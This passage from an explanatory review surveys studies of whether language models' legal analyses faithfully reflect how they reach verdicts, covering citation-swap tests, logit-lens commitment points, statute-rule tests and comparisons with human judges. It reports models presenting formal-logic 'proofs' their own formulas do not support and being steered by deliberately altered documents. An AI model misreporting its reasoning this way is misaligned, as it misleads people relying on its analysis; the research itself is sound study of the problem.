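| Qwen3 8B | 13.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.8% | 51.7% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The paraphrase baseline changed verdicts less than half as often as the balanced article swap in every model. This is decent evidence that naming a different article has an effect of its own, though for Qwen3 14B the counts were only four changed verdicts and nine. The other three data sets had no paraphrase baseline.

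Both Qwen3 models changed their verdicts more often for the placeholder, an invented article, than for a real one. The high rate may reflect sound reasoning rather than instability, because nobody can violate a provision that does not exist. A model that reasoned this way would reverse every finding of a violation, which in a balanced sample is about half the cases, close to what Qwen3 14B did. The placeholder therefore cannot serve as a simple measure of noise.

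Results from a single kind of edit should be treated with caution. *ICE* (2026) tested seven language models with several kinds of edit and found that the measured faithfulness of an explanation could differ by up to 44 percentage points depending on the kind used. Sadhu and colleagues also tried a second pair of authorities for ECHR and SCOTUS. With the second ECHR pair, Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 14 (discrimination), Qwen3 8B changed its verdict in 55.6% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the first pair, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 63.3%, compared with 36.7%.

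With 30 cases, one changed verdict moves a rate by more than three percentage points. Qwen3 14B's rate of 31.0% has a 95% confidence interval of 13.8% to 48.3%. The researchers compared every pair of models on ECHR and SCOTUS, and only one of the 30 differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing, so the ranking of the models means very little.

### A citation that may be redundant

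Replacing the precedent's name in CaseHOLD left the rest of the excerpt, the five possible holdings and the correct choice among them unchanged. In the terms used for Dana's story, this is a neutral edit, and a careful reader who could work out the holding from the excerpt ought to give the same answer under either name. Careful reading could therefore produce the result that looks the worst for the models, in which some almost never changed their answer and Qwen3 8B did not change it in any of the 18 usable cases.

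The low rate could mean that the model ignores citations, or that it doesn't need this one because the excerpt already contains enough information. Sadhu and colleagues accept both readings. A tester could try to tell them apart by shortening the excerpt until the name was the main clue left. If the model then recalled what the real precedent decided and chose correctly, changing the name should matter a great deal.

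The models that changed their answers more often may even have been worse at reading the cases. Llama 3 8B changed its answer in 21.7% of cases, the highest rate on CaseHOLD, although nothing relevant to the correct choice had changed except a possible memory cue. The study ran no paraphrase baseline on this test, so ordinary instability in the model's answers could also explain the rate.

### When does the model settle on a verdict?

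The experiment also tried to find the point in the written analysis at which the model had made up its mind. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each position, called the hidden state. The researchers applied the model's own output layer to the hidden state at the end of each sentence, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which verdict the model was leaning towards at that point:

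word probabilities = softmax(W × normalised hidden state)

The matrix W turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every word, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. For SCOTUS and ContractNLI, the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They counted a reading as confident only if one answer was at least 1.5 times as probable as the other, so 30% against 25% would not count.

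The commitment step is the earliest sentence from which the reading stays confident and unchanged until the end. Suppose the readings after each of six sentences are unclear, no, yes, unclear, yes, yes. The commitment step is the fifth sentence rather than the third, because the reading became unclear again after the third. If the last reading is unclear, the case has no commitment step and is excluded from this part of the analysis.

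If a model committed to a verdict before it first named the authority, naming the authority could hardly have produced the verdict. This happened in none of the ECHR cases, but that is weak evidence against early commitment. The models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, and the first reading of the verdict came at the end of that sentence. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore had almost no chance of catching an earlier commitment.

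The researchers also checked whether the model named the authority again at or after the commitment step. On the main ECHR test, the six smaller models did so in 20.0% to 70.0% of cases, and these rates did not rise and fall with the flip rates. On SCOTUS, Qwen3 14B named the issue again in every case but changed its verdict least often, while the 70B model named it again in only 10.0% of cases and changed its verdict most often. Repeated mentions therefore seem to be a poor guide to an authority's influence, since a model can use Article 8 throughout its reasoning without repeating the words, or repeat them without any effect on the verdict.

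The researchers hypothesize that the model first names the authority as a formality and then decides mainly from the facts. They did not test this, which would require changing the model's internal representation of the authority partway through the reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changed. The readings are also rough. For ECHR, "violation" and "no violation" are several tokens long, so the researchers had to sort the model's 200 most likely next tokens with a list of keywords. Adjusting for the keywords' uneven frequency moved the commitment step in 8 of 30 cases.

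### Does training on legal reasoning help?

Legal-Δ is a model trained for legal reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. This training might tie its verdicts more closely to the law than those of ordinary models, which may cite authorities as a formality. On ECHR, ContractNLI and CaseHOLD, its flip rates were within the range of the other models. On SCOTUS, its flip rate was 70.0%, second only to the 70B model's, but it never named the issue area again after committing to a verdict.

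Sadhu and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the model. Its developers published only an adapter, a small set of changes to apply to an existing model, and never released the exact model it was made for. Sadhu and colleagues therefore applied the adapter to the closest public model, Qwen2.5 14B. The mismatch might have damaged the result, so they also ran Qwen2.5 without the adapter on the same ECHR cases.

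Accuracy rose from 73.3% without the adapter to 83.3% with it, so the adapter probably did not seriously damage the model. The flip rate rose from 26.7% to 33.3%, a difference of two cases out of 30. The share of analyses that named the article again after the commitment step fell from 56.7% to 20.0%. The adapter clearly changed the model's writing, but the evidence that it changed how far the verdict depended on the article is much weaker. The original Legal-Δ might behave differently.

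### Does the analysis logically support the answer?

Another way to examine a written analysis is to check whether its conclusion follows from it. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) did this with non-disclosure agreements from ContractNLI. Each problem gives a passage from an agreement and a statement about the parties' rights or duties. The passage entails the statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is, and contradicts it if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the correct answer is "neutral".

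Strict logic is more demanding than ordinary legal reading. One agreement allows the recipient to use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Whether the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement is strictly "neutral", because the agreement might not state the purpose of disclosure. A lawyer would probably accept the inference anyway. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples, they changed 109 answers, 71 of them from entailment to neutral. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest.

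They then compared three ways of answering. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated the passage and the statement into formal logic and then worked out the answer from the formulas. In the third, the model did the translation, but a program called Z3 worked out the answer. Z3 determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons from formulas | Z3 reasons from formulas |
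|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Translating the problem into logic helped Claude a great deal and two other models slightly, while DeepSeek and gpt-oss did a little worse. More importantly, the models' answers often departed from their own formulas. A model would report an entailment or contradiction as the result of formal reasoning when running Z3 on the same formulas showed that neither held. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when the invalid inputs are excluded.

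For someone relying on the analysis, this is a serious fault, because the formulas look like a proof of the answer but are not one. The answer can still be right. In the table, every model was more accurate than Z3 working from that model's own translation, partly because some translations produced code that would not run, which counted as an error. But Claude's code always ran in the end, and Claude was still 8.5 percentage points more accurate than Z3. The translations sometimes left out a necessary assumption or added one that was not in the contract, and a model could reach the right answer by departing from a bad translation.

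None of this shows what caused the model's verdict. Entailment is a relation between sentences, so it doesn't depend on how the model came to write them. Under the definition of burglary, the six findings against Dana entail her guilt even if the model would have convicted her without them.

Conversely, a clause can lead a model to its answer even if the answer follows logically only with an assumption the model left unstated, as in the example about the purpose of disclosure. When a model's answer departs from its formulas, the model may have chosen the answer beforehand, or tried to follow the formulas and made a mistake. Z3 gives the same result in either case.

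Some methods therefore measure support and influence separately. *NSF-CoT*, a method for checking answers to questions about a supplied text, tests whether the text supports each step of the reasoning. It also changes facts in the text to estimate which ones the model relied on for each step. Han and colleagues similarly count an output as faithful only if its reasoning is internally consistent and also affects the answer.

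Wang and colleagues' data could support a test closer to the ones on Dana. For some neutral examples, they wrote a second statement that differs only slightly but does follow from the passage. One agreement covers information in whatever form someone discloses or records it. By their strict standard, the statement that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information is neutral, but the same statement about recorded information is an entailment. Scoring these as pairs would show whether a model's answer responds to the missing assumption. The published accuracy figures combine all the examples, so they do not show this.

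### Right answers with faulty steps

A reader can also check the analysis step by step for mistakes. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* for 175 multiple-choice questions from a student guide to US civil procedure. Each question came with the relevant rules, so the models did not have to remember them. The five models, all now old, were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

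In one question, Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course. She may stay in Denver afterwards and has no definite plan to leave. Under the rule, a person's domicile is the state where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely, so Marla's is Colorado. Many models chose Montana because the course lasts only two years.

The researchers used GPT-4o to check every step for three faults: misreading the law or the situation, inventing facts, and bringing in something irrelevant. GPT-4o's own answers were correct 73.7% of the time, but about 40% of those correct answers came with at least one step marked faulty, so only 44.5% of its analyses had both a correct answer and no marked fault. Most individual steps passed, including 78.4% of GPT-4o's. Mishra and colleagues think this is because much of each analysis restates the question, and the mistakes are concentrated in the few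 steps that draw a new inference.

Student markers also examined 30 analyses from each of the other four models and found fewer cases of a correct answer with faulty steps.

| Model | Correct answers with a faulty step, marked by GPT-4o | Correct answers with a faulty step, marked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 4 of 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 3 of 10 |
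| GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 3 of 18 |

These shares follow from the published scores. The paper's separate tally of the human marks differs slightly and shows only one faulty analysis among GPT-4 Turbo's 17 correct answers. The human sample is small, but GPT-4o also seems to have marked too strictly, since it found fault with 4 of the 16 GPT-4 Turbo analyses that the human markers had passed completely.

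GPT-4o's marking of one analysis of the Marla question is doubtful. The analysis correctly placed her domicile in Colorado but described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous". GPT-4o marked this as a misinterpretation, on the grounds that her plans were open-ended rather than ambiguous. But Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous when they explain the question, so the analysis may have been no worse than theirs.

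They infer that models often rely on superficial patterns from their training, because models produce correct answers more often than error-free analyses. That would explain the gap, but there are other possible explanations. A model may make a mistake in a step that doesn't affect the result, or make two mistakes that cancel out. In a multiple-choice test, it can also reject the wrong options for good reasons and then describe the right one badly. An error-free analysis is no better evidence that the stated reasoning led to the verdict, since a model could choose Colorado because Denver is the last city the story mentions and then write a flawless paragraph about her intent.

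A tester would have to change Marla's intent to learn whether it affected the verdict. Suppose she has signed a contract for a job in Montana that starts when the course ends, and she intends to return for it. She no longer means to stay in Denver indefinitely, so her domicile should remain Montana. If the model still answers Colorado, its paragraph about her intent did not drive the first verdict, even if each step was sound.

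## Do models apply the rule they are given or one they remember?

A tester can also keep the facts the same, change the rule, and see whether the verdict follows the new rule. Sadhu and colleagues swapped one treaty article for another, which changed the legal question. In this test the question is always whether Dana committed burglary, and only the definition of burglary changes.

Suppose Dana forces the door at 2 p.m., and the prompt contains a burglary statute that does not require the entry to happen at night. She is guilty under that statute. A model that acquits her on the ground that burglary must happen at night has instead applied the common-law definition, which probably appeared many times in its training data. The table adds an invented statute that covers only daytime entries.

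| Definition in the prompt | Entry at 2 a.m. | Entry at 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Common law: at night only | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Modern statute: at any hour | Guilty | Guilty |
| Invented statute: by day only | Not guilty | Guilty |

A model that always followed the common law would get both cases right in the top row, one in the middle row and neither in the bottom row. The tester should also ask for a verdict with no definition in the prompt, because some models may default to a modern statute rather than the common law. Such a model would convict Dana at 2 p.m. under the modern statute even if it had ignored the definition in the prompt.

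### Tax law and nonsense statutes

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, ran an early version of this test on text-davinci-003, then the most capable GPT-3 model. They asked the model 100 two-choice questions about nine sections of the US tax code, with and without the text of the law.

Without worked examples, adding the statute to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy from 38% to 71%, the best result in the study. With ten worked examples, accuracy was 57% with or without the statute. GPT-3 had also memorized some of the tax code, but poorly. When the prompt left out the statute, its output described section 152(d)(2)(A) as covering brothers and sisters, although that provision covers children and their descendants.

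Blair-Stanek and colleagues could not tell how much this faulty memory affected the answers, so they generated statutes that no model could have seen. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and a parkinse is any "portle" or any "frestes". When asked whether the subsection defining "soultratessly" applies to Alexis, who is a portle, GPT-3 wrongly answered that it does.

GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on the simplest of these statutes. In about 97% of its errors on statutes with nonsense words, it applied a provision that did not apply. The correct answer was "no" for half of the questions. If its errors on the simplest statutes followed the same pattern, GPT-3 got more than 40% of the questions whose answer was "no" wrong, and almost none of the others.

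GPT-3 had no remembered rule about portles, so recall cannot explain these errors. The layout of the statutes cannot explain them either, because GPT-3 did about equally well when the same definitions appeared as numbered sentences. Two worked examples raised its accuracy to 100% on the simplest statutes and 81% on the most complex. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can misapply a rule for reasons other than memory.

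### Remembering the case instead of the rule

The test material may also have been in a model's training data. Arvin (2025) checked for this in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, using CaseHOLD, the five-option test on holdings that Sadhu and colleagues also used. GPT-4o mini rewrote the excerpts with invented case names and citations, and GPT-4o then answered the original and rewritten versions of the 5,314 questions.

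GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over the five answer positions, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. This is some evidence that GPT-4o did not depend on recognising the names. Arvin calls the result inconclusive. The rewriting typically changed only about 10% of the text, so a model that had memorised the passage might still recognise it. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o applies the rule it is given or one it remembers, because the legal content stayed the same.

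### Majority, minority and invented rules

American states often answer the same legal question differently. Most enforce reasonable noncompete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor after leaving, but California enforces almost none. Doyle and Tucker used these differences as a natural experiment in a 2026 workshop paper, *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*.

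They covered three areas of law: damages, noncompete agreements and hearsay (roughly, the use of out-of-court statements as evidence). In each area they compared a majority rule adopted by most states, a minority rule adopted by few, and a hypothetical rule adopted by none. They assumed that rules adopted by more states appear more often in training data. They wrote 8 to 12 straightforward fact patterns per area, built so that each rule changes the outcome. They prompted the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question and gave it the rule to apply.

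Models did best on majority rules, less well on hypothetical ones and worst on minority rules. Doyle and Tucker conclude that how well models do on legal tasks may depend on how closely the tasks resemble their training data, and that a common rule may interfere with a rarer one that contradicts it. They also say benchmarks built from common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason about law. Their abstract gives the ranking without accuracies or model names, so it does not show how large the gaps were or whether the strongest models had them. The set contains only 24 to 36 fact patterns.

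It is hard to explain why the hypothetical rules came in the middle. If accuracy depended only on how often a model had seen a rule, they should have come last. Interference does not obviously explain the result either, since a hypothetical rule can contradict the majority rule as much as a minority rule does. One possibility is that legal texts usually discuss a minority rule alongside the majority rule, so mentioning one makes the model more likely to produce the other. A hypothetical rule would not have this association because it was invented.

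The number of possible answers may also matter. Three rules can produce three different sums of damages, but a statement is either admissible or not, so at least two of the three rules must agree on a simple question about admissibility. If an invented burglary statute requires both night-time and a weapon, for example, Dana is not guilty at 2 p.m. under either the statute or the common law, so a model that ignored the statute would still be right. If some hypothetical rules overlapped with the majority rule in this way, models would have scored better on hypothetical rules than on minority rules even without applying the hypothetical ones.

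### Recall, difficulty or doubt?

A model that does badly on a rare rule may be recalling the common one. But the rare rule may also be harder to apply, perhaps because it has more conditions or less familiar wording. Or the model may treat the quoted rule as a mistake. A user who quotes a burglary statute with no night-time element might have left out a line, and a careful lawyer would at least ask. A model that adds that element without saying so gets the test question wrong, but it may have been able to apply the rule as written.

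When only two verdicts are possible, wrong verdicts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. If a model wrongly acquits Dana at 2 p.m. under the modern statute, its verdict matches the common law whatever caused the mistake. Testers therefore also need cases in which the two rules agree. Dana is guilty under both definitions at 2 a.m., so a model that applies the common law from memory should be right at 2 a.m. and wrong at 2 p.m. If the statute is too hard for the model, we expect errors at both hours.

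To further check whether the rare rule is simply harder to apply, a tester can rewrite both the common and the rare rule with invented terms, keeping the logical structure of each. If the model still does worse on the rare rule, the structure is probably the problem. If the gap disappears, it probably came from the model's familiarity with the original rules, either because it recalled the common one or because it doubted the rare one.

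To reduce doubt, the prompt can state that the statute is complete and that the model must apply it even where it differs from real law. Results from this control are harder to interpret, because the instruction also draws attention to the statute and may weaken the model's recall of real law.

| Control | If the model recalls the common rule | If the rare rule is harder | If the model doubts the prompt |
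|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases where both rules agree | Few errors | Errors remain | Few errors |
| Rewrite both rules in nonsense words | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap closes |
| State that the rule is complete and binding | Gap may narrow | Gap mostly remains | Gap closes |

Asking the model to state the governing rule before it decides also helps show which rule it is using. A model that adds "at night" to a statute without those words has probably recalled the common law, while one that quotes the statute correctly but warns that it looks incomplete is expressing doubt about the text. This is only supporting evidence, because the written analysis may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

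Doyle and Tucker's ranking counts somewhat against doubt about the rule as the main cause. If doubt were the main cause, models should do worst on rules that no state has adopted, yet they did better on those than on real minority rules. The difficulty of the rules is harder to dismiss as a cause, because rules invented for an experiment may be tidier than rules that courts and legislatures have developed over decades.

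### Old law and new law

Changes in legislation are another source of competing rules. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) revised statutes in 31 ways, such as widening an offence, removing a condition or changing the sentence. It compared the predictions of five models, including language models and older prediction systems, before and after each revision. The models were reliable when the outcome should have stayed the same and struggled when it should have changed, which is the pattern a model would produce if it ignored every revision.

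The language models adapted better only when the revision changed the sentence. All the models also handled explicit revisions better than implicit ones made through rephrasing. Han, Yang and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on matching keywords. If so, a strong memory of the old statute cannot fully explain the problem, because the models also have trouble understanding the new text.

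Newer models have trouble with a related task in which they must choose the law themselves. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021, but the earlier law still generally governs disputes about events before that date. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, and compared the provisions that each model chose with those the court had cited:

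score = provisions on which model and court agree, including the version ÷ all provisions chosen by either

All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 0.70 when the court had applied the new law and below 0.25 when it had applied the old law. The models used extended reasoning or high effort where available. Citing the Civil Code where earlier law governed accounted for 69% to 94% of each model's errors, weighted by the number of provisions a case required.

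Missing knowledge of the old law is a poor explanation for the low scores on old-law cases. The models were right at least 88% of the time when Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from. A short reminder to consider the timing of events and retroactivity also helped, although it gave no rule for choosing between versions of the law. It raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.237 to 0.416 at high effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from below 0.15 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort improved only from 0.014 to 0.113.

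These gains suggest that models often default to the new law even when they could have chosen the right one. However, the published comparison covers only old-law cases, where a reminder that pushed models towards older law in general would also raise the score. Running the same comparison on new-law cases would show whether the reminder makes models better at choosing or only changes their default.

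Extended reasoning did not reliably improve results. When the prompt had no reminder, Qwen3 30B scored 0.292 on old-law cases without extended reasoning and 0.020 with it. When the prompt included the reminder, the reasoning version did better than the other. So extended reasoning may help a model that has already started checking which law applies, but do little otherwise.

Models do not always favour newer law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports an audit of three AI systems on Indian contract law. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, correctly answered all 20 questions on settled doctrine but only 7 of 10 on specific relief (remedies such as ordering a party to perform a contract) and the 2018 amendments. Perplexity got 6 of those 10 right and Meta AI got 5. The researchers suspect that older judgments outweigh the amendments in the models' training data. Ten questions are too few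 to establish this, and the topics may differ in difficulty. Still, the contrast with China is another reason to measure a model's default before testing a new rule.

### When the supplied text overrides memory

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) found models making the opposite mistake. They used a language model to help write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing, correcting or extending it. The tested models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with documents containing misleading changes to details such as dates, scope or the relationship between provisions.

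| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Six of the seven models scored lower than that with altered documents, which means the changes led them towards wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Gemini must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 56.5% of the questions. The prompt allowed the models to discount documents that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

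Molfetta and colleagues treat this as excessive deference to authority and argue that larger models are more prone to it. But Llama, which was misled least by the altered documents, also gained the least from the correct ones, so it may have made less use of the documents in both cases. They also argue that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine, where they ran the same kind of test. That is clearly true of the two gpt-oss models, but four of the seven models were less accurate with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones.

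A common rule interfered with the supplied one in Doyle and Tucker's experiment, while supplied documents overrode memory in Molfetta and colleagues' experiment. This is probably partly because the memory was stronger in the first case. Many legal texts state the majority rule on hearsay, but few discuss how one obscure EU regulation affects another. The form of the material may matter too, since the supplied documents were official ones whose altered details pointed towards a wrong option. A tester could separate these effects by presenting the same unusual burglary rule once as a single sentence and once within a full statute, then repeating the comparison with a less familiar offence.

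The two experiments also have different criteria for success. In Doyle and Tucker's test, a model is correct if it follows the supplied rule, but a model that follows an altered EU document is wrong because the question is about actual EU law. A prompt that changes the definition of burglary should therefore state whether the model must decide Dana's case under the new definition or the law in force.

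## Do human judges pass the same kind of test?

Human judges do not reliably pass this kind of test. In one experiment, US federal judges decided an appeal differently depending on who the defendant was, which had no legal bearing on the case, and they did not mention the defendant's identity in their written reasons. GPT-4o later decided the same case according to precedent, regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. Whether that makes it the better judge depends partly on what judges are supposed to do, which legal scholars dispute.

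### One appeal, two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, varied two features of a case: a weak precedent and a set of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Each judge decided only one of the four resulting versions. In Dana's case, the second change would be like describing her as either remorseful or boastful, which has no bearing on whether she committed burglary.

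The 32 judges had 55 minutes each. For the case, Spamann and Klöhn slightly modified a real appeal from an international tribunal and added fictitious briefs on a single, easily understood issue of law. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's traits would.

Instead, the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. With about 16 judges per defendant, 45 points is a difference of about seven judges. The 95% margin of error for a comparison of this size can reach 35 points either way, so the defendant's traits probably did matter, but how much is unclear. The experiment could easily have missed a precedent effect of 20 points.

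The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but not the defendant's traits. Language models often similarly fail to mention hints that researchers plant in questions. The precedent had no measurable influence on the judges' decisions, so a judge's discussion of a legal authority is weak evidence that it affected the result.

This doesn't mean that every judge's reasons were unfaithful. Each judge saw only one version, so the experiment can't show which judges would have decided differently for the other defendant. It also can't show whether judges were unaware of the influence or noticed it and didn't mention it. Those who noticed would have had a motive not to mention it, since judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards litigants, as *Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out.

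A larger experiment gave a different result for sympathy. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Perhaps a war crimes defendant arouses stronger feelings than a party to a traffic case. The law had surprisingly little effect in both experiments.

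### The same appeal, decided by GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. They tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the human judges, but none worked.

Law students had already produced the same result as GPT-4o. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 91 students from elite US law schools with the federal judges (31 by this paper's count) and found that the two groups responded to opposite factors.

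| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | War crimes appeal | Little or none | Strong |
| 91 law students | War crimes appeal | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal | Strong | Little or none |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None detected |

One possible explanation is that students and models both learn law largely from written sources. If judges leave sympathy out of their opinions, someone who learns from those opinions will see precedent given as the reason for the result. But this can't be true of models in general, because many models in the Chinese study by Hu and colleagues gave different sentences when the defendant's sex or wealth was changed.

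GPT-4o's strong response to precedent is also not clearly correct. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately chose a weak precedent, which gives a judge a reason to decide one way but doesn't settle the case. The appeal therefore has no clearly correct verdict, unlike Dana's burglary case, and a decision-maker who let the precedent settle it might be giving that precedent more weight than the law does.

The statistics also measure different kinds of variation. An experiment with 31 people samples 31 different views of the law, whereas repeated runs of GPT-4o sample the variation within one model. More runs would measure GPT-4o's response to this appeal more precisely, but they wouldn't show how other models would respond or how GPT-4o would respond to other appeals.

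The two Chicago researchers who wrote *Judge AI* later gave the car-accident case to GPT-5. Part of the experiment compared a rule, which fixes the result in advance, such as a speed limit, with a standard, which leaves more to judgment, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. GPT-5 followed the law without error under both. The judges followed it more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5's record is impressive, but it covers only verdicts.

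### Is it a mistake to ignore sympathy?

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the term with a 15-day deadline for appeals. A party files on day 16 because the lawyer was in hospital, and the statute has no exception. A formalist judge dismisses the appeal, while another judge might accept it because of the rule's purpose and the unfairness of dismissal.

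The lawyer's illness decides the case for one judge but is irrelevant to the formalist, so a tester who labels it a neutral edit sides with the formalist. In some courts, that could be legally wrong. Koref and colleagues quote the Czech Constitutional Court, which has held that excessive formalism leading to an extremely unjust conclusion violates fundamental rights.

A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, similarly suggests that the result of the war crimes experiment may show either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom.

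The argument that the judges were being wise is weaker here than in the deadline example. The lawyer's illness explains why the party missed the deadline, so it bears on whether enforcing the deadline would be fair. Spamann and Klöhn chose traits that had no such connection to the legal issue. If those traits changed the judges' view of that issue, the change is hard to defend as an exercise of discretion, especially since the judges didn't defend it themselves.

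However, a model that correctly ignores sympathy when deciding guilt may wrongly ignore it when sentencing. Suppose Dana stole the jewellery to pay for her child's medicine. She is still guilty of burglary, but many judges could legitimately give her a shorter sentence. A tester could ask the model for both a verdict and a sentence, with and without the sick child. If neither changes, the model may be overlooking a legitimate reason for leniency. If the verdict changes, sympathy has influenced the finding of guilt, where it has no legal weight.

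### How much do people disagree?

Ordinary readers disagree with one another, so before calling a model's answers unusual, it helps to know how far a typical person's answers are from the average. Critics of legal AI often point out that models give unstable or unusual answers. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* argued that models fail an "ordinary reader test" because their design involves random and arbitrary choices.

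*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) used data that the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had collected on the ordinary meaning of words to compare individual people and models with the average human answer to questions such as "is a taco a sandwich?" The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from that average. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 24.1, so the models were about as far from the average as individual people were.

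These figures measure disagreement, not faithfulness, and a model can get close to the average answer by hedging. Suppose 60 of 100 people are certain that a taco is a sandwich and 40 are certain that it isn't. The average answer is 60%, and people differ from it by a mean of 48 points. A model that knew nothing about tacos and answered 50% to every question would differ from it by only 10.

Choi argued from his data that off-the-shelf models are unreliable judges because their answers depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated how often GPT-4.1's verdict would flip across 2,000 rewordings of each of his five legal scenarios, all of which came from heavily contested appeals. The verdict would flip at most 3% of the time in two scenarios and roughly 30% to 50% of the time in two others. These estimates are uncertain because Choi's two measures of the model's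 confidence can disagree widely. For one scenario, one measure implies flips in at least 28% of rewordings and the other in at most 3.5%.

Sentencing researchers have also used human disagreement as a benchmark. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper argues that the models are therefore closer to any plausible correct sentence, but that doesn't follow. Suppose two judges give sentences of 20 and 40 months, and a model gives 35. The model is 5 months from the average, and each judge is 10 months from it. But if the correct sentence is 20 months, the model is off by 15 months and the judges by an average of only 10. The average also preserves any bias the judges share.

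### A contract question with a known answer

Arbel and Hoffman's main experiment avoids this problem because the contract's text, rather than human agreement, determines the correct answer. They hid a clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would resolve, and asked people and models which of four outcomes it required. Lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and a group of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 88.3%.

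A second question tested whether those who answered the first correctly understood the details of the hidden clause. About 26% of human respondents answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% for the models. In one especially hard dispute, a drinks company told its supplier that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause required the company to pay for bottles produced in response to a forecast. Many lawyers wrongly chose the more conventional arrangement, under which only a signed purchase order would create a duty to pay.

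The models did better than the lawyers on that first question, but all 84 of their correct answers were paired with a wrong answer about the price. Most chose the price stated elsewhere in the contract. People did much better on this second question. A reader who saw only the first answers would have overestimated how much the models had worked out about the clause.

This answer key works because the question is what the parties wrote. A judge may also have to decide whether a clause is fair or enforceable, and the hidden text can't be used to check that decision.

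### Should human performance be the standard?

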